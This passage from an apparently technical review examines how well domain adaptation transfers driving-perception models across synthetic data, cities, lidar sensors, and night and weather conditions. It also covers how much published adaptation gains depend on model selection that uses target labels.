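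Englert and colleagues doubt that a few points of mIoU justify the added complexity of adaptation, and they do not consider it a key technology for self-driving cars. They would keep it as a fallback for when the domains differ greatly and target labels are missing. Their main assumption is that the labelled source data are varied enough to cover the target, which they acknowledge may be hard to guarantee.

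They also chose an easy target, Cityscapes, which has no heavy rain or snow. They wanted a narrow target so they could test whether networks could specialise without forgetting. They reason that companies will record unlabelled video when it is convenient and rely on the source data to teach the network about fog and hail. That may be true, but the experiment doesn't show how much adaptation adds when the target is unlike anything in the source data. It therefore gives good grounds for trying varied source data first, but weaker grounds for dismissing adaptation in general.

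The source-only model trained on varied real data came within about two points of the supervised reference, so labels from other places had already provided most of the benefit of labels from Boston. The experiment therefore doesn't make Boston training labels more necessary, but it does weaken the claim that adaptation is responsible for the near-supervised accuracy.

### What 186 labelled images add

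Englert and colleagues also gave the network labels for 186 target images, one sixteenth of the Cityscapes training set. At an hour and a half per image, labelling them would take about 280 hours, compared with roughly 4,500 for the whole set.

Training first adapted the network from the synthetic images to unlabelled Cityscapes images in the usual way. It then repeated the same procedure with the 186 labelled images as the source and the unlabelled Cityscapes images as the target.

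| First-stage source data | 186 labels, no adaptation | 186 labels, with adaptation | All 2,975 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5, SYNTHIA, UrbanSyn | 83.0 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| BDD, Mapillary Vistas, ACDC | 83.5 | 84.7 | 84.7 |

With adaptation, training on one sixteenth of the target labels matched training on all of them, whether the source data was synthetic or real. This was adaptation's best result in the experiment. Because the network still trained on some target labels, the result concerns how efficiently it used them.

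Even without the synthetic data, the same network scored 83.5 when trained on the 186 labelled images and the remaining Cityscapes images without labels. This was 1.3 points higher than the best adapted model, which had about 59,000 labelled synthetic images but no target labels.

*TC-ADA* (Yan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) needed still fewer labels. It used a foundation model and an already adapted network to choose which target images people should label, favouring images that were typical of the target domain and contained rare classes. With 23 to 46 labelled images in four driving benchmarks, and 140 in a fifth, its models came within 1.9 points of full supervision. The adapted network was useful, but partly because it helped choose which images to label.

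### People, riders, trains and sidewalks

A 2.8-point gap in mIoU could be spread across all 19 classes or come mostly from one. Results for individual classes are therefore more informative, especially those for people, whom a car could hit.

The next table gives some of them for GTA5→Cityscapes, with figures from Fan and colleagues, Cheon and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues. The last two rows show Rein++ with DINOv2 before and after adaptation.

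| Model | Person | Rider | Bicycle | Train | Sidewalk | Mean of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older network, source-only | 59.4 | 35.3 | 24.9 | 0.1 | 15.6 | 37.1 |
| AdaptSegNet (2018) | 58.5 | 27.6 | 28.1 | 3.9 | 36.0 | 42.4 |
| DAFormer (2021) | 72.2 | 44.7 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 70.2 | 68.3 |
| HRDA (2022) | 79.0 | 52.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 | 74.4 | 73.8 |
| MIC (2022) | 79.8 | 56.1 | 68.5 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 75.9 |
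| Cheon and colleagues (2026) | 80.3 | 55.2 | 70.0 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 77.4 |
| Rein++ (2025), source-only | 81.1 | 52.5 | 62.7 | 65.9 | 61.9 | 70.9 |
| Rein++ (2025), adapted | 83.8 | 65.9 | 65.7 | 85.8 | 63.4 | 76.9 |

AdaptSegNet raised the mean by 5.3 points but lowered the score for riders by 7.7 points and the score for people on foot slightly. Later methods improved on all of these classes, and the score for trains rose from almost zero to above 80. But the most recent gains from adaptation are uneven. In Rein++, adaptation added 20 points for trains and 13 for riders but under 3 for people on foot, whom the source-only model already recognised fairly well. Riders are still difficult. Their IoU of 65.9 means that for every 100 rider pixels the network labels correctly, it gets about 52 wrong, by either missing rider pixels or labelling other pixels as rider.

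The adapted Rein++ model has a higher mean IoU than MIC, but its IoU for sidewalks is almost 17 points lower. With a larger version of DINOv2, its mean rose by 0.1 and its sidewalk IoU fell to 57.8. Higher scores for vehicles offset the sidewalk loss in the mean. MIC, the older model, might well be the better choice for a car that has to stay on the road.

Accuracy on a single class can also collapse without warning, as evaluation against target labels showed in two studies. Wei and colleagues normally freeze the foundation model's weights and train only a small added module and the final layers. When they removed that module and retrained the whole network, the IoU for bicycles dropped from 65.7 to 0.3, although motorcycles, traffic signs and sidewalks improved. The mean was 71.5, still above DAFormer's. In the 2026 experiments of Fan and colleagues, a final round of self-training raised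 the mean from 53.1 to 54.4 but cut the score for trains from 10.8 to 0.2.

The choice of source data affects some classes far more than others, as the second benchmark shows. MIC scores 67.3 when it adapts from SYNTHIA and 75.9 when it adapts from GTA5, but these scores are not directly comparable because SYNTHIA lacks three classes. Over the 16 classes both benchmarks share, MIC averages 76.5 from GTA5. The method and the target images are the same, so the difference of about 9 points comes from the source data.

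When MIC adapts from SYNTHIA rather than GTA, its IoU is 50.5 instead of 80.1 for sidewalks and 7.8 instead of 56.9 for fences. It recognises people and riders slightly better from SYNTHIA, so those classes don't explain its lower overall score. Fan and colleagues attribute the difficulty of this benchmark to the layout of SYNTHIA's scenes, which is less like that of real streets.

Newer methods have only slightly narrowed the gap between results from SYNTHIA and GTA5. In 2026 Cheon and colleagues reached 68.8 from SYNTHIA, with 52.7 for sidewalks. A mid-sized version of VFM-UDA++ reached 69.7 from SYNTHIA and 79.1 from GTA5. The claim that adaptation nearly matches real labels therefore depends on good synthetic data as much as on the method, and it would not hold for adaptation from SYNTHIA alone.

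### Streets outside the benchmark

The WildDash2 scores give some idea of how the networks perform on roads that resemble neither the source nor the target images. Adapting to Cityscapes raised the WildDash2 score for all five source collections, by between 0.8 and 3.5 points. For the synthetic collections, Englert and colleagues point out that WildDash2 also consists of real images, so adapting to any real street images could help.

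The pretrained network again mattered more than adaptation. Englert and Dubbelman report that MIC, with its older network, scored 60.1 on WildDash2 after adapting with all the available synthetic and real images, while the DINOv2 network scored 65.5 after training on GTA5 alone.

The ranking of the models also changes between the two datasets. Training on all the Cityscapes labels as well as synthetic source data gave one network an advantage on Cityscapes, the target domain, where it scored 85.1 against 83.0 for the source-only network trained on BDD, Mapillary Vistas and ACDC. The source-only network's more varied labels gave it an advantage on WildDash2, where it scored 73.9 against 72.2.

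Training on a small set of target labels can even reduce accuracy on other datasets. When Englert and colleagues trained this second network further on the 186 labelled Cityscapes images, without adaptation, its Cityscapes score rose slightly, to 83.5, but its WildDash2 score fell from 73.9 to 71.7. With adaptation in both stages, the WildDash2 score was 73.8, so the unlabelled images seem to have kept the network from specialising too narrowly. If the company's few labelled Boston images all came from dry summer days, this protection might matter more to it than the extra point on the benchmark.

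## How well does adaptation carry a model to another city, country or sensor?

The company already has labelled images of real streets and wants to take a detector from Germany to Boston, probably with new cameras and perhaps with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Its problem therefore differs somewhat from moving from a video game to Cityscapes. Englert and colleagues found that adaptation added nothing when varied real images already covered the target, but they tested this on Cityscapes, which is an easy target. Moves between countries and sensors are harder, and adapted models usually end up further from the supervised reference.

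### Rome, Rio, Tokyo and Taipei

In *No More Discrimination*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2017) built an early benchmark for adapting models between cities. They took a network trained on Cityscapes and tested it on Google Street View images from Rome, Rio de Janeiro, Tokyo and Taipei. They collected 3,200 images of each city, in pairs showing the same place at different times. Fifteen image-processing experts labelled 100 test images per city, using 13 of the Cityscapes classes.

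The method used adversarial alignment, first on whole images and then class by class using pseudo-labels. It also ruled out cars, people and other movable classes for anything that appeared in both images of a pair, since such things are probably fixed in place.

| mIoU, 13 classes | Source-only | Adapted | Gain | Supervised reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 38.2 | 42.9 | +4.7 | 43.8 |
| Rio | 38.5 | 42.5 | +4.0 | 49.1 |
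| Tokyo | 39.2 | 42.8 | +3.6 | 48.3 |
| Taipei | 35.1 | 39.6 | +4.5 | 46.4 |

The same network scored 64.6 on Cityscapes images from Frankfurt, so it lost 25 to 30 points in the four other cities, and adaptation recovered about four. It did slightly better in Tokyo than in Rome, which doesn't fit Chen and colleagues' view that accuracy fell with distance from Frankfurt. It did worst in Taipei, where scooters fill the roads and shop signs cover the buildings. The Street View cameras probably account for some of the loss in all four cities.

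In Rome the adapted network came within a point of the supervised reference, but that reference was weak. Chen and colleagues trained it on 90 labelled images, tested it on the other 10, and repeated this ten times. The reference scored only 10.6 on buses, against 37.5 for the adapted network, presumably because so few images contained a bus. It would have scored much higher overall if it had been trained on thousands of labelled images.

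Adaptation helped some classes far more than others. Scores rose by 7 to 20 points for motorcycles, 7 to 12 for sidewalks and 1 to 8 for pedestrians. The score for riders rose in three cities but fell from 11.0 to 9.4 in Taipei.

The score for sky, normally one of the easiest classes, fell by 5 to 11 points in Rome, Rio and Tokyo. Most of the fall in Rome and Tokyo came with whole-image alignment. Label shift may be the cause, if Street View images contain a different share of sky.

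### From Boston to Singapore

The networks of 2017 are obsolete, but few newer benchmarks test transfer between cities. *CityGen* (2026) describes systematic evaluation across cities as limited and introduces a benchmark that covers perception, segmentation and planning.

In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), researchers trained SparseDrive, a network that turns camera images into a planned path, on only the Boston part of the nuScenes dataset. They then tested it in three districts of Singapore. Because the same dataset covers both cities, the sensors and labelling rules stayed largely the same, so the experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the city.

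The researchers used test-time adaptation, in which a network keeps adjusting itself to unlabelled input while it runs. The table gives the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, and the share of planned paths that would have led to a collision.

| Location | Path error, unadapted | Path error, adapted | Collisions, unadapted | Collisions, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
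| Boston | 0.61 m | – | 0.01% | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |

Adaptation helped in every district but removed only 10% to 36% of the extra path error. The collision rate stayed at least six times as high as in Boston, although the Boston rate is so small that rounding makes such ratios unreliable. Traffic in Singapore drives on the left, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this from the effects of other differences between the cities.

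Results also varied widely within Singapore. Before adaptation, the collision rate in Holland Village was five times that in Queenstown, and adaptation helped least in the districts where the network did worst. A single average for Singapore would have hidden these differences from a company deciding which districts to include in its ODD.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapted a driving policy from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh. The policy had no recordings of local drivers to imitate, so it was trained with a reward function, a formula that scores how well it drives. The adapted policies did substantially better than the unadapted one in both cities. This is encouraging because the same reward function and settings worked in both, without tuning for each city. But the reward function provides a definition of good driving, which unlabelled video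 does not.

### Cars of the wrong size

A lidar returns a cloud of points in space, and a detector uses them to draw a three-dimensional box around each car it finds. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared such detectors across five datasets. One of them, KITTI, was recorded around Karlsruhe, Germany, in clear weather and daylight. The other four come from American cities, though nuScenes also includes Singapore.

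On Waymo's data, a detector trained on KITTI had an average precision of 12.3 on a scale from 0 to 100, while one trained on Waymo's own labels scored 67.9. A box counted as correct only if its IoU with the true box, measured by volume, was above 0.7. Both scores are for cars within 70 metres that were at most partly hidden by other objects.

The German detector found most of the American cars, and its main fault was the size of the boxes it drew around them. When Wang and colleagues corrected the dimensions of the box around each detected car, without changing its position or direction, the score rose from 12.3 to 63.0.

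The average car in KITTI's German data is 3.89 metres long, 1.62 wide and 1.53 high, while the average car in Waymo's American data is 4.80 by 2.11 by 1.79. Suppose the detector centres its box perfectly on an average American car but gives it the dimensions of an average German one. The box has a volume of 9.6 cubic metres and lies entirely inside the true box of 18.1, so the IoU is 9.6 / 18.1 ≈ 0.53. The benchmark counts this as a miss, but a driving system would still have detected the car, with its rear end placed almost half a metre too far forward.

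The correction is simple. For height, width and length, one computes

Δ = mean size in the target − mean size in the source

and adds Δ to every labelled car in the German training scenes, stretching the lidar points inside the box to fit. The detector then trains a little longer on these altered scenes. Adding Δ directly to the finished detector's boxes worked much less well, because the detector had already enlarged its boxes somewhat in response to the larger cars, so the addition overcorrected.

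| Average precision | Unadapted | Size-corrected | With 10 labelled target scenes | Supervised reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI → Waymo | 12.3 | 49.4 | 55.3 | 67.9 |
| KITTI → Argoverse | 22.3 | 38.2 | 37.3 | 44.2 |
| Waymo → KITTI | 13.2 | 47.1 | 51.8 | 68.9 |
| Argoverse → KITTI | 31.4 | 40.5 | 42.8 | 68.9 |

Correcting with three numbers closed two-thirds of the gap from KITTI to Waymo. But these numbers describe the target, even though the method uses no labelled target scenes. In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues calculated them from the target dataset's labelled boxes, which a company without labels could not do. They also tried car sales figures, which put the average new car at 5.15 metres long in the United States and 4.40 in Germany. This worked slightly less well, but still much better than no correction.

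The company could therefore look up the average size of cars in Massachusetts without labelling any streets. But it would first have to know that size was the problem, which Wang and colleagues found by comparing the detector's boxes with true ones. Unlabelled scans would have shown many differences at once, including one that was easier to see than car size but mattered less. Waymo's scans contain about ten times as many points per car as those of nuScenes, and a classifier could tell almost perfectly which dataset a car's points came from.

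The benefit of the size correction also depends on which datasets the model moves between. The correction helped less between American datasets and sometimes made results worse. It should do little for pedestrians, whose average size differs less between the datasets.

### Changing the lidar

Each of these datasets uses its own lidar, so a test across countries is usually also a test across sensors. For example, the lidar in nuScenes has 32 laser beams, while those in KITTI and Waymo's data have 64, so the same pedestrian returns fewer points in nuScenes.

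More varied training data helped a lot with cameras but may help less with lidar. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that training on several datasets together gave worse results than training on each one alone. Transfer also depends heavily on the pair of datasets. In *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026), networks that had seen no target data transferred much better between Waymo and nuScenes than to or from KITTI.

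The most detailed recent results are for lidar segmentation, in which the network assigns a class to every point. *Improving Multimodal Distillation for 3D Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift* (Michele, Boulch and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-step method called MuDDoS.

1. A lidar network learns to reproduce the features that DINOv2 computes from camera images of the same scene. This requires a camera and a lidar that record together, but no labels, so it can use scans from the target domain.
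2. The researchers freeze this network and train a small classifier on top of it with source labels.
3. The classifier trains further on its own confident pseudo-labels for target scans.

The table gives mIoU over ten classes. SemanticKITTI consists of KITTI scans with a label for every point.

| Source → target | Source-only | Adapted | Supervised reference | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
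| nuScenes → SemanticKITTI | 44.6 | 52.1 | 72.4 | 27% |
| SemanticKITTI → nuScenes | 55.1 | 66.4 | 83.8 | 39% |
| nuScenes → Waymo | 37.1 | 69.1 | 83.4 | 69% |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 64.6 | 70.5 | 83.8 | 31% |
| Mean | 50.4 | 64.5 | 80.9 | 46% |

This is a large advance, as the best earlier method averaged 46.1, which is lower than the new network's score without adaptation. But the adapted network is still 16 points below the supervised reference on average, compared with a gap of 2.8 points for the best model adapted to Cityscapes. Based on these benchmarks, the company would have much less reason to do without training labels if it changed its lidar as well as its city.

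In adaptation from nuScenes to Waymo, the first step raised the score from 37.1 to 67.1, and self-training then added two points. In the reverse direction, self-training lowered the score by 1.3 points.

Whether a model uses lidar intensity, the strength of the returning pulse, could matter more than the adaptation method. When Michele and colleagues removed this input from an older network trained on SemanticKITTI, its score on nuScenes rose from 22.0 to 49.9 without any adaptation. Removing it from another network, trained on nuScenes and tested on Waymo, lowered the score by more than five points. The researchers could tell which choice was better because they had target labels to score against.

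Adaptation from nuScenes to Waymo raised the IoU for pedestrians from 41.3 to 81.2, but adaptation from Waymo to nuScenes raised it by less than a point. The IoU for sidewalks fell in two of the four transfers. The IoU for bicycles rose in all four, but reached only 10.5 from SemanticKITTI to nuScenes.

No single method is best everywhere. *Multi-Modal Assistance for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on Point Cloud 3D Object Detection* (2025) tested an adaptation method on three object detectors and three pairs of datasets, and the method came first in seven of the nine combinations.

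### Night and bad weather

Darkness and weather change how a street looks but leave most of its objects and their meanings unchanged, which should suit adaptation. Researchers usually start from Cityscapes and adapt to Dark Zurich, a set of night images, or to ACDC, which has 4,000 labelled images split evenly among fog, night, rain and snow (Humes, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *RAFT*).

*ACDC* (2021) reported that most adaptation methods brought marginal gains at best on its new dataset. Figures from Wei and colleagues and from Englert and Dubbelman show that scores have since risen substantially.

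| mIoU after adaptation from Cityscapes | Dark Zurich | ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| DAFormer | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| HRDA | 55.9 | 68.0 |
| MIC | 60.2 | 70.4 |
| VFM-UDA++, mid-sized | 68.7 | – |
| Rein++ | 71.5 | 78.4 |

Much of the recent rise comes from better pretrained networks. Wei and colleagues also trained a model with the same approach on Cityscapes alone, and it scored 77.6 on ACDC. Adaptation added less than a point. Without adaptation, the model scored 79.5 in snow, 78.2 in rain and 76.4 in fog, but only 70.6 at night.

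It is hard to tell how far these scores are from what target labels would achieve, because neither paper trains its own network on labelled images from the two datasets. The best supervised network in the 2021 ACDC paper scored 75.0 on ACDC and 80.4 on Cityscapes, so bad conditions lowered its score by about five points even with labels. Rein++ scores higher without ACDC labels, but it uses a far stronger pretrained network, which would presumably gain from those labels too. The comparison with Humes and colleagues is also between unequal networks. They reached 73.2 with a small set of target labels and a network of 64 million parameters, while the version of DINOv2 behind the best Rein++ score has more than a billion.

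Scores for individual classes remain unpredictable at night. On Dark Zurich, switching Rein++ to a larger version of DINOv2 raised its mean score from 70.9 to 71.5, but its score for sky fell from 92.5 to 51.2. Its score for bicycles improved, but only to 51.4.

Some weather tests use only simulated weather. *UniDA3D* (2026) adapts a 3D detector to night, haze and rain using nuScenes images altered by software, and scores it on altered images too. This is convenient for comparing methods because the scene and its labels stay the same. However, the company would still not know whether the detector copes with real drops on the lens or headlights reflected in a wet road.

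### Signs, road rules and class definitions

Adaptation is less reliable when an object's correct label changes between domains as well as its appearance. Benchmarks rarely test this. For example, segmentation benchmarks such as Cityscapes put all traffic signs in one class, so a network only has to find a sign, not identify which sign it is.

In Japan, a stop sign is a red triangle that points down. In Germany, a white triangle of that shape with a red border means "give way". A network adapted from Germany to Tokyo could label every pixel of a Japanese stop sign correctly and get a perfect score, even if the car's sign classifier then misidentified it as a give-way sign. Even finding the signs was difficult in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, where adaptation roughly doubled the IoU for traffic signs in all four cities but reached at most 22.2, in Rome. Modern networks would find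 signs much better, but a higher IoU still would not show that the signs would be classified correctly.

The closest evidence on a change in road rules is the transfer from Boston to Singapore, where adaptation recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. This is consistent with the view that models transfer badly between different road rules, but doesn't prove it, because the streets also changed.

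There is more direct evidence that datasets define classes differently. Wang and colleagues point out that the Ford F-Series, a pickup, is labelled as a car in Argoverse but sometimes as a truck in nuScenes. Waymo's labels put all vehicles in one class, so a detector trained on them tends to classify trucks as cars. As with the fences in Cityscapes, a developer can't tell from unlabelled video which rule to follow. They have to read the labelling instructions, or look at some labelled examples, and decide which definition the car needs.

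MuDDoS has the same problem. Michele and colleagues had to match classes across datasets, and they paired "bus" in nuScenes with "other vehicle" in SemanticKITTI. From nuScenes to SemanticKITTI, the IoU for this class was 1.7 before adaptation and 4.9 after it. From nuScenes to Waymo, where both datasets have a class for buses, it reached 75.9. The mismatch probably explains much of the difference. The matching also excludes SemanticKITTI's cyclists and motorcyclists from the score, so the 52.1 for nuScenes to SemanticKITTI doesn't measure how well the network recognises them.

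The typical member of a class can change even when the definition of the class stays the same. *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?* (2022) identifies two such difficulties in photographs from different parts of the world: objects appear in different surroundings, and a class contains different varieties of the object. *GeoNet* (2023) found that the common and rare classes also differ widely between regions, which is label shift. Scooters would be an example of both label shift and different surroundings, since they are more common in Taipei than in Frankfurt and appear in different traffic.

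### How much road do the test sets cover?

The labelled test sets behind these results are small compared with the area in which a fleet drives. Chen and colleagues use 100 labelled images for Taipei, which covers about 270 square kilometres, so there is one image for every 2.7 square kilometres. ACDC has about 1,000 labelled images for each condition, including those meant for training.

Lidar test sets contain more frames, but the frames are successive, so they cover little driving time. Michele and colleagues tested on 4,071 frames from SemanticKITTI, which is less than seven minutes of driving at KITTI's rate of ten scans a second. Their 6,019 test frames from nuScenes cover about 50 minutes of driving in Boston and Singapore, at two labelled frames a second. By comparison, a fleet of 100 cars, each on the road for ten hours a day, would drive 1,000 hours a day.

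The number of frames also matters less than where they come from. Chen and colleagues picked places at random across each city, so their 100 images may well represent Rome better than 4,071 consecutive scans represent Karlsruhe. But 100 images contain few buses or riders, so the scores for those classes can depend on a handful of objects. The company would need wide coverage and enough examples of each important class, separately for night, rain and snow if its ODD included them.

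## How much of a published gain survives a fair test?

Adaptation produces a pool of candidate models, and a published score usually comes from the one that did best on labelled target images. The company would have a similar pool but no Boston labels, so it might deploy a much weaker candidate. Weak baselines can also inflate published gains. If researchers tune their adapted model carefully but copy the source-only score from an older paper, part of the difference comes from the tuning.

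Most research on these problems concerns image classification, where training takes little enough compute to repeat thousands of times. Two datasets are especially common. Office31 has pictures of 31 kinds of object from Amazon and from two types of camera. OfficeHome has 65 kinds of object, shown in art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs.

### Target labels in the code

Musgrave and colleagues looked at 49 adaptation papers that leading conferences accepted between 2015 and 2021. Of these, 35 had official code, which shows how the researchers chose their models. Thirty used accuracy on all the labelled target data, two used a labelled subset, and one combined target labels with a measure of consistency. Only two of the 35 chose models without target labels.

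The papers rarely disclosed this. Only 11 of the 35 mentioned a selection method, and only two of those used the same method in their code. Six papers reported using reverse validation, importance weighting or deep embedded validation, none of which needs target labels, but the code for five of those papers used target labels.

The practice continued after 2021. In *Towards Unsupervised Model Selection for Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, Yu, Deng and colleagues (2024) report that researchers adapting object detectors usually choose the model that scores best on the target domain's validation set, or even its test set.

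### Gains after equal tuning

Musgrave and colleagues then reran the methods from 20 papers under equal conditions. They used the same type of network, optimiser and batch size throughout, and tried 100 random hyperparameter settings for each method on each of 19 pairs of domains. They still used target labels to choose the best settings, so the experiment tests whether the gains hold against equally tuned baselines, not whether good settings can be chosen without those labels.

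The table compares their results with those in papers from 2021. Each figure is the best method's lead over a baseline on the pair of domains where that lead was largest.

| Lead in percentage points | Office31, published | Office31, rerun | OfficeHome, published | OfficeHome, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the source-only model | 26.5 | 16.4 | 32.5 | 12.7 |
| Over DANN (2015) | 15.7 | 5.6 | 20.3 | 7.9 |

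On OfficeHome, about 60% of the published lead over both baselines disappeared. Averaged over all 12 OfficeHome domain pairs, the source-only model scored 62.6% and the best method 69.8%. Musgrave and colleagues note that papers seldom rerun old baselines, which may therefore have gone years without proper tuning. Seven of the 29 variants they tried scored below the source-only model, even when they used target labels to choose the variants' settings.

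The rerun also has limits. It used 20% fewer training images than the original papers, and some methods may have needed a different optimiser or batch size to do well. It also tested the models on target images not used for adaptation, which is harder than the usual test but closer to what a car would face.

### How to choose without target labels

The simplest score for selecting a network without target labels is accuracy on held-out source images. The company would pick whichever adapted network did best on German images, hoping it would also do best in Boston.

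Importance weighting, a method from 2007, improves on this by giving more weight to the source images that look most like target images. If p(x) is how common an image x is in the source domain and q(x) how common it is in the target domain, then

estimated target error = average over source images of w(x) × error(x), with w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

Suppose night scenes make up 10% of the German images and 50% of the Boston images, and the detector is wrong on 5% of day images and 30% of night images. Its error rate on the German images is 7.5%. Weighting each German night image by 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 and each German day image by 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 gives an estimate of 17.5% for Boston. This estimate is correct if day and night scenes are otherwise alike in the two places.

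In practice nobody knows p and q, so *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) gets the weights from a domain classifier. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of German and Boston images and gives a German image an 80% chance of being from Boston, that image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. At 99% the weight is 99, so a few unusual images can dominate the estimate.

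Their method, deep embedded validation (DEV), reduces this problem in two ways. It computes the weights from the adapted network's features, in which the two domains look more alike, so extreme weights are rarer. It also uses the fact that the weights should average 1:

DEV = mean(wℓ) + η (mean(w) − 1), with η = −Cov(wℓ, w) / Var(w)

Here ℓ is the loss on an image. If the sample happens to contain too many images with large weights, the second term corrects for it. But when the weights hardly vary, Var(w) is close to zero and η can become enormous. Musgrave and colleagues saw this in their experiments.

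Importance weighting also assumes that identical images have the same correct label in both domains, which is false for yellow road lines, and that every kind of target image also occurs in the source data. If the company has no German images of heavy snow, weighting cannot show how the detector performs in it.

Other scores use only the network's output on target images. Entropy, for example, ranks the model with the most confident predictions highest. But a network can be confident and wrong, like the street-scene networks that stopped recognising people during self-training. A network that gave every image the same label with complete confidence would get a perfect entropy score.

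A variant called information maximisation guards against this:

IM = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

The first term is high when the network uses all the classes about equally often. This creates a new problem if some classes are more common than others. If 10% of Boston images contain a pedestrian, a network that is always right and fully confident scores 0.33 (with natural logarithms). A network that confidently reports pedestrians in half of the images scores 0.69, although at least 40% of its answers are wrong.

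For each target image, soft neighbourhood density (SND), from 2021, measures how many other target images have similar features, on the theory that a good network groups the members of each class tightly together. The score is also high if the network has collapsed and gives every image nearly the same features.

Reverse validation, also called circular validation, takes the most work. The company would adapt a network from Germany to Boston and use it to label the Boston images. It would then treat those labels as true, adapt a second network from Boston back to Germany, and compare its predictions with the real German labels. If the first network had labelled Boston badly, the second should do badly in Germany. The method at least doubles the training time, and it can compare whole training runs but not the checkpoints within a run.

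In an example that Zhao and colleagues constructed, the features align perfectly but with the two classes swapped, so the network is always wrong in the target domain. Both DEV and circular validation would still give it a perfect score. All of DEV's weights would equal 1 and the source error would be zero, so DEV would estimate a target error of zero. In circular validation, a second network that aligned the domains in the same way would swap the classes back and recover every source label.

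### How well the scores choose

In 2021, Musgrave and colleagues tested information maximisation, DEV and SND on 11 pairs of domains. On every pair, the models ranked highest by DEV and SND were no better than random guessing. The researchers then discarded every model whose source accuracy was below 98% of the source-only model's, a threshold they had set using target labels. This did not improve SND's results. DEV improved greatly but still fell 15 percentage points short of target-label selection on average, and information maximisation fell 14 points short.

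By comparison, the best method's lead over DANN was at most about 8 points on Office31 and OfficeHome. The choice of selection score therefore mattered more than the choice of adaptation method, the subject of most of the papers. Musgrave and colleagues concluded that a developer who cannot trust the score might do better to spend the money on labelling target data.

Their next study, *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022), was more encouraging. It scored a million checkpoints from ten adaptation methods on 31 pairs of domains. One of its new scores, ClassAMI, measures how well clusters of images with similar features match the network's predicted labels.

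The next table gives average accuracies for two of the ten methods, each with the label-free score that worked best for it. That score was source accuracy for DANN and ClassAMI for MCC, a method that trains the network to confuse classes less often. DomainNet126 contains clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches, and the digits task adapts a model from plain handwritten digits to an altered version of them.

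| Dataset | Source-only | DANN, target labels | DANN, label-free | MCC, target labels | MCC, label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (1 pair) | 57.6 | 92.2 | 57.6 | 69.0 | 49.9 |
| Office31 (6 pairs) | 82.9 | 87.6 | 83.6 | 88.7 | 84.9 |
| OfficeHome (12 pairs) | 63.0 | 68.1 | 63.5 | 71.4 | 68.2 |
| DomainNet126 (12 pairs) | 50.3 | 57.2 | 50.3 | 61.6 | 60.9 |

Almost none of DANN's gain survived. Adaptation could add 35 points on the digits, but selecting by source accuracy returned the unadapted model. The same happened to six of the ten methods on DomainNet126. Source accuracy ranked most of the checkpoints sensibly there, but it ranked the unadapted model first, and only the top-ranked checkpoint is used.

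MCC kept 10.6 points of its 11.3-point gain on DomainNet126 and 5.2 of 8.4 on OfficeHome. It kept about a third of its gain on Office31, and on the digits it scored below the source-only model. A good method with a good score can therefore keep most of the gain from adaptation, but it can also do worse than no adaptation, and a developer without target labels would not know which had happened.

With the best score for each of the ten methods, the average loss ranged from 1.7 to 6.3 points, excluding the digits. These figures are optimistic because the researchers needed target labels to find out which score worked best for each method.

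*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) tested 15 scores for choosing models without target labels, using six adaptation methods and 21 pairs of domains. The correlation between score and target accuracy ranged from −0.60 to 0.65, so choosing by some scores was worse than choosing at random. The best score was V-measure, which, like ClassAMI, compares clusters with predicted labels. Used with the adaptation method MCC, it gave 69.7% accuracy, compared with 63.5% for the source-only model and 72.4% when models were chosen using target labels. It therefore kept about 70% of the gain that was possible with target labels.

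Choosing the right checkpoint matters because, for each of the six methods, only 15% to 48% of the adapted checkpoints beat the source-only model. Ericsson and colleagues also found that the best scores worked better on target images that the network had not used for adaptation, so the company should set aside some of its unlabelled Boston video for scoring.

Adding the source-only model to the pool of candidates provides a fallback when adaptation fails, but the score used for selection may not rank it first. Ericsson and colleagues tried this with methods that adapt without access to the source data, and many scores ranked an adapted model higher. In one case, selecting by entropy led to a model with 4.8% accuracy when the source-only model, at 56.5%, was available.

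Test-time adaptation did no better on OfficeHome, where almost every combination of method and score did worse than the source-only model. On small photographs with artificial noise, blur and fog, one of the same methods had raised accuracy from 71% to about 84% with most of the scores. Success on artificial corruption was a poor guide to success on a more realistic shift, which is a reason for caution about tests that use simulated weather.

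*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to text, tables and brain signals. It covers 51 shifts and mostly tests "shallow" methods, which transform or reweight fixed features without training a deep network.

| Selection score | Correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|
| SND, DEV, entropy | 0.06 or less |
| MixVal | 0.34 |
| Importance weighting | 0.56 |
| Circular validation | 0.71 |
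| Accuracy on target labels | 0.98 |

(MixVal blends pairs of target images and checks that the network's answers for the blends are consistent with its answers for the originals.)

Lalou and colleagues found that models with a circular validation score close to 1 had target accuracies anywhere from 0.5 to 1.0, even though the correlation between score and accuracy was 0.71. That correlation pools results from easy and hard datasets, so part of it may only reflect that both numbers are higher on easy ones, which would not help a company choose among models for a single city. The researchers did not try circular validation on deep networks because it requires training each one twice.

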